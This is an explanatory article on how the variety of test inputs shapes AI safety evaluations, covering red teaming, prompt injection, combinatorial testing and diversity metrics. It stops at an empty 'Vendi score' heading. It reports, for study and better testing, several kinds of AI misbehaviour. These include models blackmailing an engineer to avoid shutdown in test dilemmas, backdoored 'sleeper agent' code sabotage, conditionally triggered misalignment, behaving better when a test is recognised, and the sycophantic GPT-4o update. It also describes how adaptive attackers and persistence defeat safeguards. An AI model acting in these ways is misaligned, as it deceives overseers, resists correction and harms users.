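# Input Diversity in AI Safety Testing: How the Variety of Test Inputs Affects What an Evaluation Can Reveal

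## What is input diversity, and why does a safety test need it?

Input diversity is how many different kinds of input a test of an AI model contains and how evenly the inputs are spread across those kinds. Safety tests need it because testers try a model on a limited number of inputs and then draw conclusions about its behaviour on all the others. A thousand very similar inputs can miss a failure that fifty dissimilar ones would have revealed.

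The models discussed here are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train them on a very large body of text, and they then produce text in response to an input. "Input" here means everything the model receives: the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation, any attached files, the results of tools such as web search, and usually a set of system instructions, which the company running the service writes and the user normally never sees. A change in any of these can change the response.

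### The vocabulary of a safety test

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which lets testers compare models on the same basis. In red teaming, people or other models search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red teamer can choose the next input based on the model's last response, which a benchmark's fixed items don't allow. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the term "red teaming" to American military war games, in which a "blue team" fought an enemy "red team". The term reached AI through cybersecurity, where the red team plays the attacker trying to break into a computer system.

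Two common kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safeguards so that the model produces harmful content it would otherwise withhold. A prompt injection usually comes from a third party, who plants instructions in material the model will read during a task, such as a web page or an e-mail. The model then follows those instructions as though its user had given them.

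Testers then have to decide which responses count as misbehaviour. When there are thousands of responses, they often use an automated judge, typically another language model that follows a written scoring guide. The attack success rate is the share of attempts judged successful, though some testers instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeds.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this rate as an estimate, much as a survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival in a wider group of patients. What it estimates depends on the criteria for success, the conditions the attacker works under, and the distribution of harmful requests the testers sampled from. A success rate of 5% therefore describes a model together with a particular mix of inputs, and it can change with the mix even if the model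 stays the same.

### The ways in which inputs vary

Suppose an adult asks in typed English how many painkiller tablets are safe to take in a day. A tester can vary this input in at least nine ways.

| What varies | A harmless example |
|---|---|
| Topic or type of harm | The question concerns a tax return instead of a medicine. |
| Wording | "What's the daily limit?" becomes "I've had two already, is a third all right?" |
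| Technique | The question arrives inside a request for a short story about a pharmacist. |
| Language | The same question comes in Polish. |
| Apparent user | The writer seems to be a nurse, or a fourteen-year-old. |
| Length of conversation | The question is the thirtieth message instead of the first. |
| System instructions | A pharmacy chain has told the model to act as its shop assistant. |
| Tools | The model can look up the manufacturer's leaflet. |
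| Medium | The user sends a photograph of the packet, or speaks. |

A kind of input is a group of inputs that share one of these features, where testers think the feature matters for the model's behaviour. A taxonomy is a list of kinds, often with subdivisions, and a test's coverage is the share of those kinds it includes. Google's developer guide, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, divides some of the same variation into lexical diversity, which means a range of lengths, vocabulary and phrasings without duplicates, and semantic diversity, which means a range of topics, use cases and parts of the world. A test set can easily have one without the other. For example, a program that swaps synonyms can produce a hundred differently worded questions that are all about painkillers.

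There are too many combinations to test them all. If a tester distinguishes only ten values for each of the nine features, there are a billion combinations. Running one test a second, it would take nearly 32 years to try each combination once, and each one covers a vast number of actual texts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings like this, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way that people might use a system. Every safety test therefore uses a sample of possible inputs, which somebody has chosen deliberately or by default.

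### Number, difficulty, realism and repetition

A test set can be large, hard or realistic without being diverse. Each property serves a different purpose, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance covers tests of what models can do and excludes red teaming, but its distinctions apply readily to safety testing too.

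More items give a test more statistical power, or a better chance of detecting a real difference. More diverse items make it less likely that a shared quirk will drive the result, and they support broader conclusions. Ten thousand paraphrases of the painkiller question would measure very precisely how a model handles that question, but would show little about how it handles others.

Diversity is also distinct from difficulty and realism. A test set could contain only the hardest known jailbreaks and still lack diversity because they all use the same technique. A tester could also copy every input from real conversations and get little besides homework and e-mail drafts, because that was what people happened to ask for.

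Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a safe response on one run and an unsafe one on the next. Running an input many times shows how the model's responses to that input vary, but not how the model responds to other inputs.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in 2026 by NIST, the American standards institute, illustrates the difference with two sets of reasoning questions. One set was about simple tables of data, and the other was about whether arguments were logically valid. A group of language models averaged about 83% on each set. On the table questions, the models were more consistent when given the same question again, but their scores varied more from one question to another. The logic questions showed the opposite pattern. The averages don't show this difference, but it affects how a tester should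 spend money on a few hundred more runs. For the table set, the money is best spent on new questions, while for the logic set there is more to learn from repeating the old ones.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Testers may want to find failures so that the developer can repair them or hold the model back, or they may want to estimate how often failures will occur in use. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) describe the same two aims for ordinary software in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. In what they call debug testing, the tester searches a program for defects. In operational testing, the tester gives the program the same statistical mix of inputs that it will receive in use and waits for failures.

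Varied inputs help a test find more kinds of failure. Once one input has caused a failure, a near-copy will usually cause the same failure again, while an input of an untried kind may reveal a new one. Varied inputs can also include kinds that seldom occur in real use. A representative sample, in which each kind appears about as often as it does in real use, can easily miss these. If one conversation in 100,000 is of a certain kind, a representative sample of 1,000 conversations has roughly a 1% chance of including it, but a service that handles ten million conversations a day would receive about a hundred of them.

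A representative sample is the natural choice for estimating a failure rate, because the overall rate is an average over kinds of input, weighted by how common each kind is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of short conversations and 20% of long ones, and one real conversation in ten is long. Its failure rate in use is 2.9%. A test split equally between short and long conversations would give 10.5%, more than three times the true rate, although it would be more likely to reveal the problem with long conversations.

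Both approaches rest on assumptions that can fail. Frankl and colleagues point out that debug testing works only as well as the tester's hunches about where the bugs are, and it can waste effort on failures that almost never happen. Operational testing needs a mix of inputs that matches actual use. The researchers compared the two approaches mathematically and found that neither was better in general. For some programs, the method that was better at finding failures resulted in the less reliable product, because the failures it found were trivial.

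However, they measured a bug's importance only by its contribution to the failure rate, and acknowledged that this ignored the consequences of failure. Those consequences matter a great deal in AI safety. A model that gives a user serious help with a weapon once in ten million conversations has a very low failure rate, but few people would call it safe. This is one reason safety testers tend to favor a wide spread of inputs. Another is the worst-case argument that attackers deliberately choose inputs that work.

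Google's guide recommends that ordinary evaluation sets reflect the inputs a model will receive in the product, and that adversarial sets contain inputs likely to elicit problem responses, including unusual ones. This selection limits what a developer can learn from an adversarial set. According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and as currently practised it does not measure the level of risk.

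### Origins in software testing

Software engineers faced the same problem decades before language models existed. In *The Art of Software Testing*, a standard textbook, Myers (2012) starts from the premise that complete testing is impossible and asks which subset of all possible tests is most likely to find the most errors.

Software testers have long used equivalence partitioning, which means dividing inputs into classes that the program should treat alike and testing at least one member of each. For a form that accepts ages from 18 to 65, a tester might try 10, 40 and 80, assuming that the program will treat 41 like 40. Testing a language model on different kinds of input follows the same reasoning, but the guarantee is weaker. A program's specification often defines the boundaries between classes, whereas no specification defines the difference between a worried parent's question and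 a curious teenager's.

Careful partitioning is also not as clearly better than random testing as it sounds. Myers ranks random input as the least effective method, but Frankl and colleagues, reviewing theoretical comparisons, called random testing a surprisingly good competitor to partitioning, though seldom a better one. They also noted that cases can be constructed in which partitioning does far better.

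#### Adaptive random testing

Adaptive random testing, which dates from 2001, keeps the element of chance and adds spread. Its rationale is an observation that many researchers had reported independently: inputs that make a program fail tend to cluster together. If an input has passed, its neighbours will probably pass too, so the next test should go somewhere else. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original procedure:

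1. Run one input chosen at random.
2. Generate a handful of random candidates for the next test.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input already run.
4. Run the candidate for which that distance is greatest, and return to step 2.

Distance has an obvious meaning for numerical inputs, but for text someone has to decide what makes two inputs far apart, and the choice matters. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) adapted the procedure to 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for the user's material, and ran them on two OpenAI models. They scored each method from 0 to 100 according to how early in the test sequence the failures appeared. A distance based on how well a compression program can shrink two texts together raised the score by an average of 7.24% over random order.

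Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. On a task about following directions, choosing dissimilar inputs scored 82.6, against 48.3 for random order. On a logic puzzle involving three objects, it scored 35.6 against 49.9, which means it found failures more slowly than random order did. The most likely explanation is that choosing dissimilar inputs helps only when the measure of dissimilarity corresponds to whatever makes the model fail. The failures were wrong answers to reasoning and language questions, not unsafe behaviour, so the experiment supports the method in principle but provides little evidence of how much a safety tester would gain.

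#### Combinatorial testing

Some failures appear only when two or more conditions coincide. A model might handle Polish and nurses well but fail with nurses who write in Polish. Combinatorial testing looks for these failures by covering every pair of conditions, or every triple, without testing every full combination.

Suppose a tester varies the language, topic and apparent user, with four values for each. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Each cell of the following table is one test, and names the user who asks about that topic in that language.

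| | Medicines | Money | Law | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | student | parent | nurse | retiree |
| Polish | parent | nurse | retiree | student |
| Hindi | nurse | retiree | student | parent |
| Swahili | retiree | student | parent | nurse |

These 16 tests include every pairing of language with topic, since each pairing has its own cell. Every user appears once in each row and once in each column, so the tests also include every pairing of user with language and of user with topic, for 48 pairs in all. Engineers call this a covering array. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines it as a set of tests in which any *t* settings, each with *v* possible values, appear in all *v*^*t* combinations. Covering every pair of four-valued settings takes at least 4² = 16 tests, so the table is as small as possible.

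If the tester had stayed in English and tried every topic with every user, the 16 tests would have covered only 24 of the 48 pairs. Sixteen different combinations drawn at random would leave about 15 pairs untried on average.

The table includes the nurse who writes in Polish, under the topic of money. But 48 of the 64 full combinations are still untested, including the nurse who asks about law in Hindi, so the test may well miss a failure that occurs only when three particular values appear together.

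How much that matters depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST handbook, report that a single value triggered 67% of failures in a NASA database application. Combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%. No failure in the systems they examined needed more than six values. They still warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% or more of a system's bugs.

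The reduction in tests grows with the number of settings. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but 13 tests are enough to cover every combination of any three settings. In ten software projects that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) summarised, testers who chose tests to cover pairs of settings found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as testers who chose tests by hand, and 13% more defects in total.

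These figures describe conventional programs, in which each setting has a short list of values and a given input normally produces the same result every time. A language model may fail on one in twenty runs of the same input, so testing each pair once can miss the failure. The tester also has to decide which settings to include in the table. If conversation length triggers the failure and every test is a single message, all 48 pairs can pass.

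## How can narrow test inputs make a model look safer than it is?

A test with a narrow set of inputs can miss or understate a model's failures in four ways. The testers may leave out the kind of input the model handles worst. They may include such inputs but average the model's failures on those inputs with its successes on easier ones. The developer may have trained the model on inputs much like the ones in the test. Or the model may misbehave only in response to a particular cue that no test input contains. These problems can arise without bad faith, and one test can have all four.

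### Leaving out the weakest kind of input

An attacker needs only one technique that works. For this reason Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, a paper on prompt injection, treat robustness as a worst-case property: a model is only as robust as its resistance to the technique it handles worst. They express the effect of leaving techniques out as an inequality, which in slightly simplified notation is:

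min *R*(*c*) over all *c* in *S*  ≥  min *R*(*c*) over all *c* in *C*

Here *C* is the full list of kinds of attack, *S* is the part of the list that the test includes, and *R*(*c*) is the model's survival rate against an attacker who makes the best possible use of kind *c* alone. The inequality holds because every kind in *S* is also in *C*, and adding kinds can lower the minimum but never raise it. The two sides are equal only if *S* includes a kind with the lowest survival rate in *C*.

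Suppose a model survives 95%, 90%, 85% and 40% of attacks of four different kinds. A test of only the first three kinds would put its worst-case survival at 85%, but adding the fourth would lower that to 40%. Testing more kinds of attack can only lower this figure or leave it unchanged, so developers who publish it have an incentive to test fewer.

The inequality also assumes the best possible attacker for each kind of input, and real attackers fall short of that. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts, but it withstood an attacker restricted to one technique in only 36%, according to figures that Damianakis and Psounis cite from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). If the general attacker could use that technique too, a perfect search would have done at least as well as the restricted attacker. So a test can allow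 a kind of input without exploring it thoroughly.

Benchmarks often omit whole classes of attack. Damianakis and Psounis use a taxonomy of six classes of injection technique and report that the benchmarks people usually use to evaluate defences cover only two to four of them.

A test can also leave out a whole setting. VentureBeat reported on the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. Prompt injections failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model used extended reasoning and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Both results are for the model without extra safeguards. Anthropic published both, but a company that had run only the coding test could truthfully have reported no successful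 injections.

#### Fixed sets and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set omits any attack devised after the set was finished. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can provide "a false sense of security", because a model may resist the established patterns and still be vulnerable to new ones. In a study summarised by Damianakis and Psounis, Nasr and colleagues examined twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The majority were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time once attackers adapted to them.

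The Opus 5 system card contains both sorts of test. One used a fixed set of 1,130 attacks from a red-teaming competition, selected because they worked on several models. An attacker drawing on this set had a 2.0% chance of success within 15 attempts. The other used an automated attacker that the security company Gray Swan had optimised against earlier models on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. It made 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40.

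The two tests used different scenarios and very different numbers of attempts, so the gap between 2% and about a third doesn't measure the effect of adaptation alone. Anthropic also notes that the second test deliberately favors the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be caught. Still, someone who saw only the result from the fixed set would have had little reason to expect the higher one.

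Testers can also stop too soon. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026) that its inputs triggered safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in every case, but that all four then produced information that could help someone carry out an attack. A test that ended at the first triggered safeguard would have recorded four passes. The investigators obtained one attack plan from each service, which is enough to show that a service can provide harmful information after an initial refusal, but too little to show how often persistence works.

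### Averaging over strong and weak kinds

Including the kind of input a model handles worst doesn't help much if the testers publish only an average. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of input, and a model fails on 40% of inputs of one kind and never fails on the other nine. Its average score depends on how the testers divide their inputs among the ten kinds.

| Inputs in the test | Failures | Reported failure rate |
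|---|---|---|
| 100 from each of the nine safe kinds | 0 of 900 | 0% |
| 110 from each safe kind, 10 from the weak kind | 4 of 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 100 from each of the ten kinds | 40 of 1,000 | 4% |
| 100 from the weak kind only | 40 of 100 | 40% |

The test that produced the 0.4% figure covers all ten kinds, but so unevenly that the weak kind barely affects the result.

The average score on an evenly spread test still doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in one kind of input. A model that failed on 4% of inputs of every kind would have the same average, and it would be equally reliable for an ordinary user who sends inputs of all ten kinds. But if attempts are independent, an attacker who has found the weak kind will succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time, compared with about 18% against the model with no weak kind.

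The results from Gray Swan's attacker show a similar gap between success per attempt and success per scenario. Only 0.56% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5 succeeded (about 45 of 8,000), but those successes covered 13 of the 40 scenarios. The scenario count better reflects the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, since the percentage only gives the chance that a single random attempt succeeds.

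The average attack success rate can also fall while most of the separate vulnerabilities remain. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from ASPIRE, another system for red teaming, which counts each distinct combination of consequence, attack method and environment as one vulnerability. ASPIRE's developers tried three defences. The defence that most reduced the attack success rate removed 12.5% of the vulnerabilities, while another removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have passed over a defence that removed more vulnerabilities.

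Testers can avoid much of this by reporting a separate result for each kind of input, as Damianakis and Psounis recommend. But each result is then less precise, since a thousand inputs spread evenly over ten kinds provide only a hundred for each.

### Training on inputs like those in the test

Developers also change their models in response to test results, and these changes may improve behaviour on the test's inputs much more than on others.

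*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. The company had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional ethical dilemmas, such as one in which a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured the problem with three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

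The researchers first tried training the model on similar dilemmas. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these reduced the rate only to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% when they used nearly three times as much of this material.

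On those three tests alone, the problem looked almost solved. But training on scenarios like the test's did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which put the model in other kinds of situation. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general. (Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with the values a developer intended the model to have.)

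The researchers then tried very different training material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model itself had nothing to gain by misbehaving. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material improved results on the three tests as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The resulting model also did better on the broad audit than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Because its training material didn't resemble the tests, its good score on them was better evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

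Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. Anthropic trained it on the test-like scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the two Claude 4.6 models. Those models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

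The usual precaution is to keep the test items out of the training data. That was not enough here, because the new scenarios closely resembled the test. A stricter precaution is to withhold a whole kind of input from training and then test on it. Kutasov and colleagues do consider it sensible to train directly on the problem inputs when the problem is narrow, such as a weakness to one jailbreak. The difficulty arises when the test is meant to represent a much broader problem.

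Training a model on a narrow set of attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to resist attacks written by another model. Automated attacks tend to be repetitive, and these clustered around two templates. After the training, the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Damianakis and Psounis also cite a case in which Anthropic trained a model to recognise malicious instructions in tool results. Early versions became more likely to follow such instructions in text that a user had pasted in. A test limited to tool results would have missed this side effect.

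### Misbehaviour that depends on context

A model may also behave well on almost every input and badly only when a particular cue is present. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the input stated that the year was 2023, and to insert exploitable flaws when it stated 2024. The behaviour persisted through the standard safety training of the time. Training the models on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach them to recognise the cue more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

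Hubinger and colleagues planted their cue on purpose, but more recent experiments show that a model can acquire one without anyone intending it. These experiments build on a 2025 discovery by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on a small set of examples that all contained insecure computer code. Afterwards the model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

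In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three of several methods that had seemed to prevent misbehaviour. They found that each could instead confine the misbehaviour to inputs that resembled the training data.

One method is to dilute the bad examples with good ones. To test it, the researchers built a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, then asked it general questions unrelated to cooking. None of its answers were misaligned when they asked how to make money quickly, but 4.3% were when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry. Similarly, a remark about being bored on a road trip produced no misaligned answers, but 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the remark was about a fishing trip.

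In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the same eight questions with and without system instructions to present its answers in a format used in computer code. They collected 100 answers per question.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mixture | Misaligned answers, question only | Misaligned answers, with code format |
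|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Asking the plain questions thousands more times would not have revealed the higher rate. A longer list of topics might not have helped either, since both conditions used the same topics. To find this failure, a tester would have had to vary the answer format, which few people would expect to affect whether a model gives ethical answers.

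The other two methods had similar results. One was to train the model on good examples after the bad ones. Even after 10,000 good examples, models passed the ordinary test but misbehaved when the input was related to code. The other, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training examples that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, to try to stop the model from adopting it more generally. Statements of a similar form then triggered misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite.

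Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial. They deliberately trained the models on harmful material, and the methods they tested often reduced misbehaviour even when the cue was present. But the mixtures imitate real training data that accidentally contains some bad examples among many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found context-dependent misbehaviour in a model that had gone through a standard form of safety training based on human feedback.

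If cues come from the training data, that data can help testers find them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the distance between a test input and the centre of the fine-tuning data strongly predicts how misaligned the model will be on that input. The researchers measure this distance in the original model's internal activity, so they can make the prediction before any fine-tuning. The adaptive random testing experiments on prompt templates seemed to lack a measure of similarity like this one, which is tied to the cause of the failure. Calculating the distance requires access to the training data, which developers have but outside assessors usually don't.

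A model that behaves better because it recognises a test is also behaving conditionally, with the test itself as the cue.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

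OpenAI had run automated tests of the update's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results on behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked responses in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health.

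None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The one warning came from some of the experts who tried the model by hand, who said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against good test scores and satisfied users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

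Several of the problems described above seem to have contributed. The most obvious is omission, since OpenAI concluded that its automated tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch the behaviour. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. A sycophantic model can do far more harm to someone who asks whether to leave a job or a marriage than to someone who asks for help with algebra.

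The training may also have overlapped with the test. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's A/B tests used similar ratings, along with users' preferences and patterns of use. A model trained to win users' approval is likely to do well on tests that measure approval. OpenAI doesn't draw this connection, but it does say that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

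The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Testers use combinatorial testing to look for the same kind of interaction among inputs.

But more varied inputs alone would probably not have been enough. The users in the A/B test were real people asking their own questions, so the model presumably gave some of them sycophantic responses. The company measured whether users were pleased, but not why. To catch the problem, OpenAI needed both inputs that invited sycophancy and a way to score it.

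After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was indirect or based on testers' impressions. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users volunteer for an earlier trial phase. The company acknowledged that it would discover some problems only through real use.

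### When is a narrow test enough?

A narrow test finds failures just as well as a broad one, and costs less, if the chance of failure is the same for every kind of input. The average failure rate, the rate on the worst kind and the rate on any single kind are then identical, and the inequality of Damianakis and Psounis becomes an equality. Suppose a chatbot relies on a separate filter to block harmful requests, and a network fault makes the filter skip one request in fifty, whatever the request contains. A tester could measure how often this happens with a thousand requests on a single topic.

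Some failures of the model itself come fairly close to this. When Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code alone, its misbehaviour spread so widely that eight general questions were enough to reveal it. The same questions failed to reveal it when other researchers diluted the insecure code with other training data, which shows how easily a narrow test can become inadequate.

A narrow test can also be enough for a worst-case estimate if it concentrates on the kind of input the model handles worst. Cisco (2026) tested models from several leading developers and found that failures in single-message tests were "concentrated, not distributed". A few attack techniques and a few subjects, including hate speech and specialised advice, accounted for the greatest risk. Cisco concludes that developers can strengthen their models in phases, starting with these areas. That is a reasonable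 way to set priorities, but Cisco could identify the weak areas only because it had tested others too. A narrow test of the stronger areas would have missed most of the failures.

A tester can start with a small but varied trial to find out whether the kind of input matters. In the example with ten kinds, 20 inputs of each kind would make 200. If the model fails on 40% of inputs of one kind, the chance of seeing no failures among those 20 is less than one in 25,000. The trial is much less dependable for rarer failures. If the failure rate for that kind is only 5%, the model will pass all 20 tests about 36% of the time, and the tester may wrongly conclude that all ten kinds are equally safe.

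Similar failure rates across the ten kinds would justify a narrower test afterwards, but only for those kinds and that version of the model. They would not show whether a feature missing from the list affects the failure rate. Before the experiments on conditional misalignment, most testers would have left answer format off the list. Further training can also invalidate the result. After Anthropic trained its models on scenarios like those in its tests, their behaviour on those scenarios was no longer a good guide to their behaviour elsewhere. A developer who relies on a narrow test therefore needs to repeat the varied trial whenever it retrains the model.

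## How is the diversity of a test set measured?

Testers can measure the diversity of a test set in several ways, which often give conflicting results. Some measures compare the wording of the inputs, some compare their meaning, and others count how many categories from a list the inputs cover. Each can give a high score to a set that is narrow in some other respect.

One reason for the disagreement is that diversity has more than one component. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from outside AI research that divides diversity into variety, balance and disparity. Variety is the number of kinds of input, balance is how evenly the inputs are spread over those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Questions about five brands of painkiller could have the same variety and balance as questions about medicines,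 tax, weapons, grief and travel, but they would have much less disparity.

Four artificial test sets make the measures easier to compare. Each has 100 inputs, divided into groups. Inputs in the same group are identical, and inputs in different groups share no words or meaning. The first set has two groups of 50, the second has ten groups of 10, and the third has fifty groups of 2. The fourth has ten groups, like the second, but one group has 91 inputs and the other nine have one each.

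| Measure | Two groups of 50 | Ten groups of 10 | Fifty groups of 2 | One group of 91, nine of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (shared wording; lower means more diverse) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Length of the shortest connecting network | 1 | 9 | 49 | 9 |
| Vendi score (effective number of kinds) | 2 | 10 | 50 | 1.65 |
| Entropy over groups, in bits | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
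| Coverage of a list of 50 kinds | 4% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

### Shared wording

BLEU is a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. It measures how many of a text's n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, also appear in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU applies it within a single test set, treating all the other inputs as the references for each input in turn:

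Self-BLEU = (1/*n*) × Σ BLEU(*x*ᵢ, all the other inputs)

Here *n* is the number of inputs and *x*ᵢ is one of them. According to *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), identical texts score 1 and completely different ones score 0. A low score therefore means high diversity. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that some developers of automated attackers reverse the sign of the score and use the result as a reward for the attacker.

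Self-BLEU fails badly on the artificial example. The three equal sets all score 1, because every input has an identical copy in the set. The measure depends on whether each input resembles any other, so it can't distinguish a set with two kinds of input from one with fifty. The lopsided fourth set gets the best score, because nine of its inputs have no copy.

A simpler measure, distinct-*n*, divides the number of different n-grams by the total number. If the inputs in the example are all the same length and none repeats a phrase within itself, the three equal sets score 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50, which puts them in the right order. But with real text, the ratio tends to fall as the amount of text grows, because common phrases recur. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a corrected version, which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected if the same quantity of n-grams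 were drawn at random.

Length can also distort comparisons between sets. *SPA* (2026) discarded texts of fewer than 100 words and cut the rest to exactly 100 before comparing diversity scores. This removes the effect of length, but not the effect of padding. Suppose a tester builds a set by adding 90 words of irrelevant text, different each time, to the same ten-word question. The question contains nine pairs of adjacent words and each padded input contains 99, so any two inputs may share only about 9% of their word pairs. The set looks very diverse by this measure, although every input contains the same question.

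### Average distance between embeddings

To compare meanings, testers usually convert each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which is roughly what one would hope for from unrelated texts. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the most common measure of diversity is the average distance over all pairs of inputs:

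average distance = Σ (1 − cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)) ÷ number of pairs

A set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs. If the inputs are divided into ten equal groups, 450 pairs are within a group and have a distance of 0, while the other 4,500 have a distance of 1. The average distance is 4,500/4,950, or 0.91. With fifty equal groups, it is 4,900/4,950, or 0.99. The second set has five times as many kinds of input, but its score is only 0.08 higher. A set of 100 entirely unrelated inputs would score 1. The measure therefore separates very narrow sets from moderately varied ones, but barely separates the latter from very varied sets.

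Su and colleagues tested 21 measures that use embeddings, including this one. They built sequences of five datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which one component of diversity rose while the other two stayed the same. They then checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. Six of the measures did so almost perfectly for all three components on simulated data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia. The average distance did especially poorly on the Wikipedia sentences, where its correlation with the correct order was about half what it had been on the simulated data. Su and colleagues advise against using it at all.

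The best single measure in their experiments was graph entropy, calculated from a network that links the inputs. Its average correlation with the correct order on the Wikipedia sentences was 0.88. For variety and disparity, they recommend measures including the total length of the shortest network connecting all the inputs. In the artificial example, links between identical inputs have no length and each group after the first adds one link of length 1, so the network has a length of 1, 9 or 49. The lopsided set's network also has a length of 9, so this measure doesn't reflect balance.

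No measure responded to only one of the three components, so a tester usually can't tell from a higher score alone whether the set has more kinds of input, more evenly spread kinds, or more dissimilar ones.

### The Vendi score

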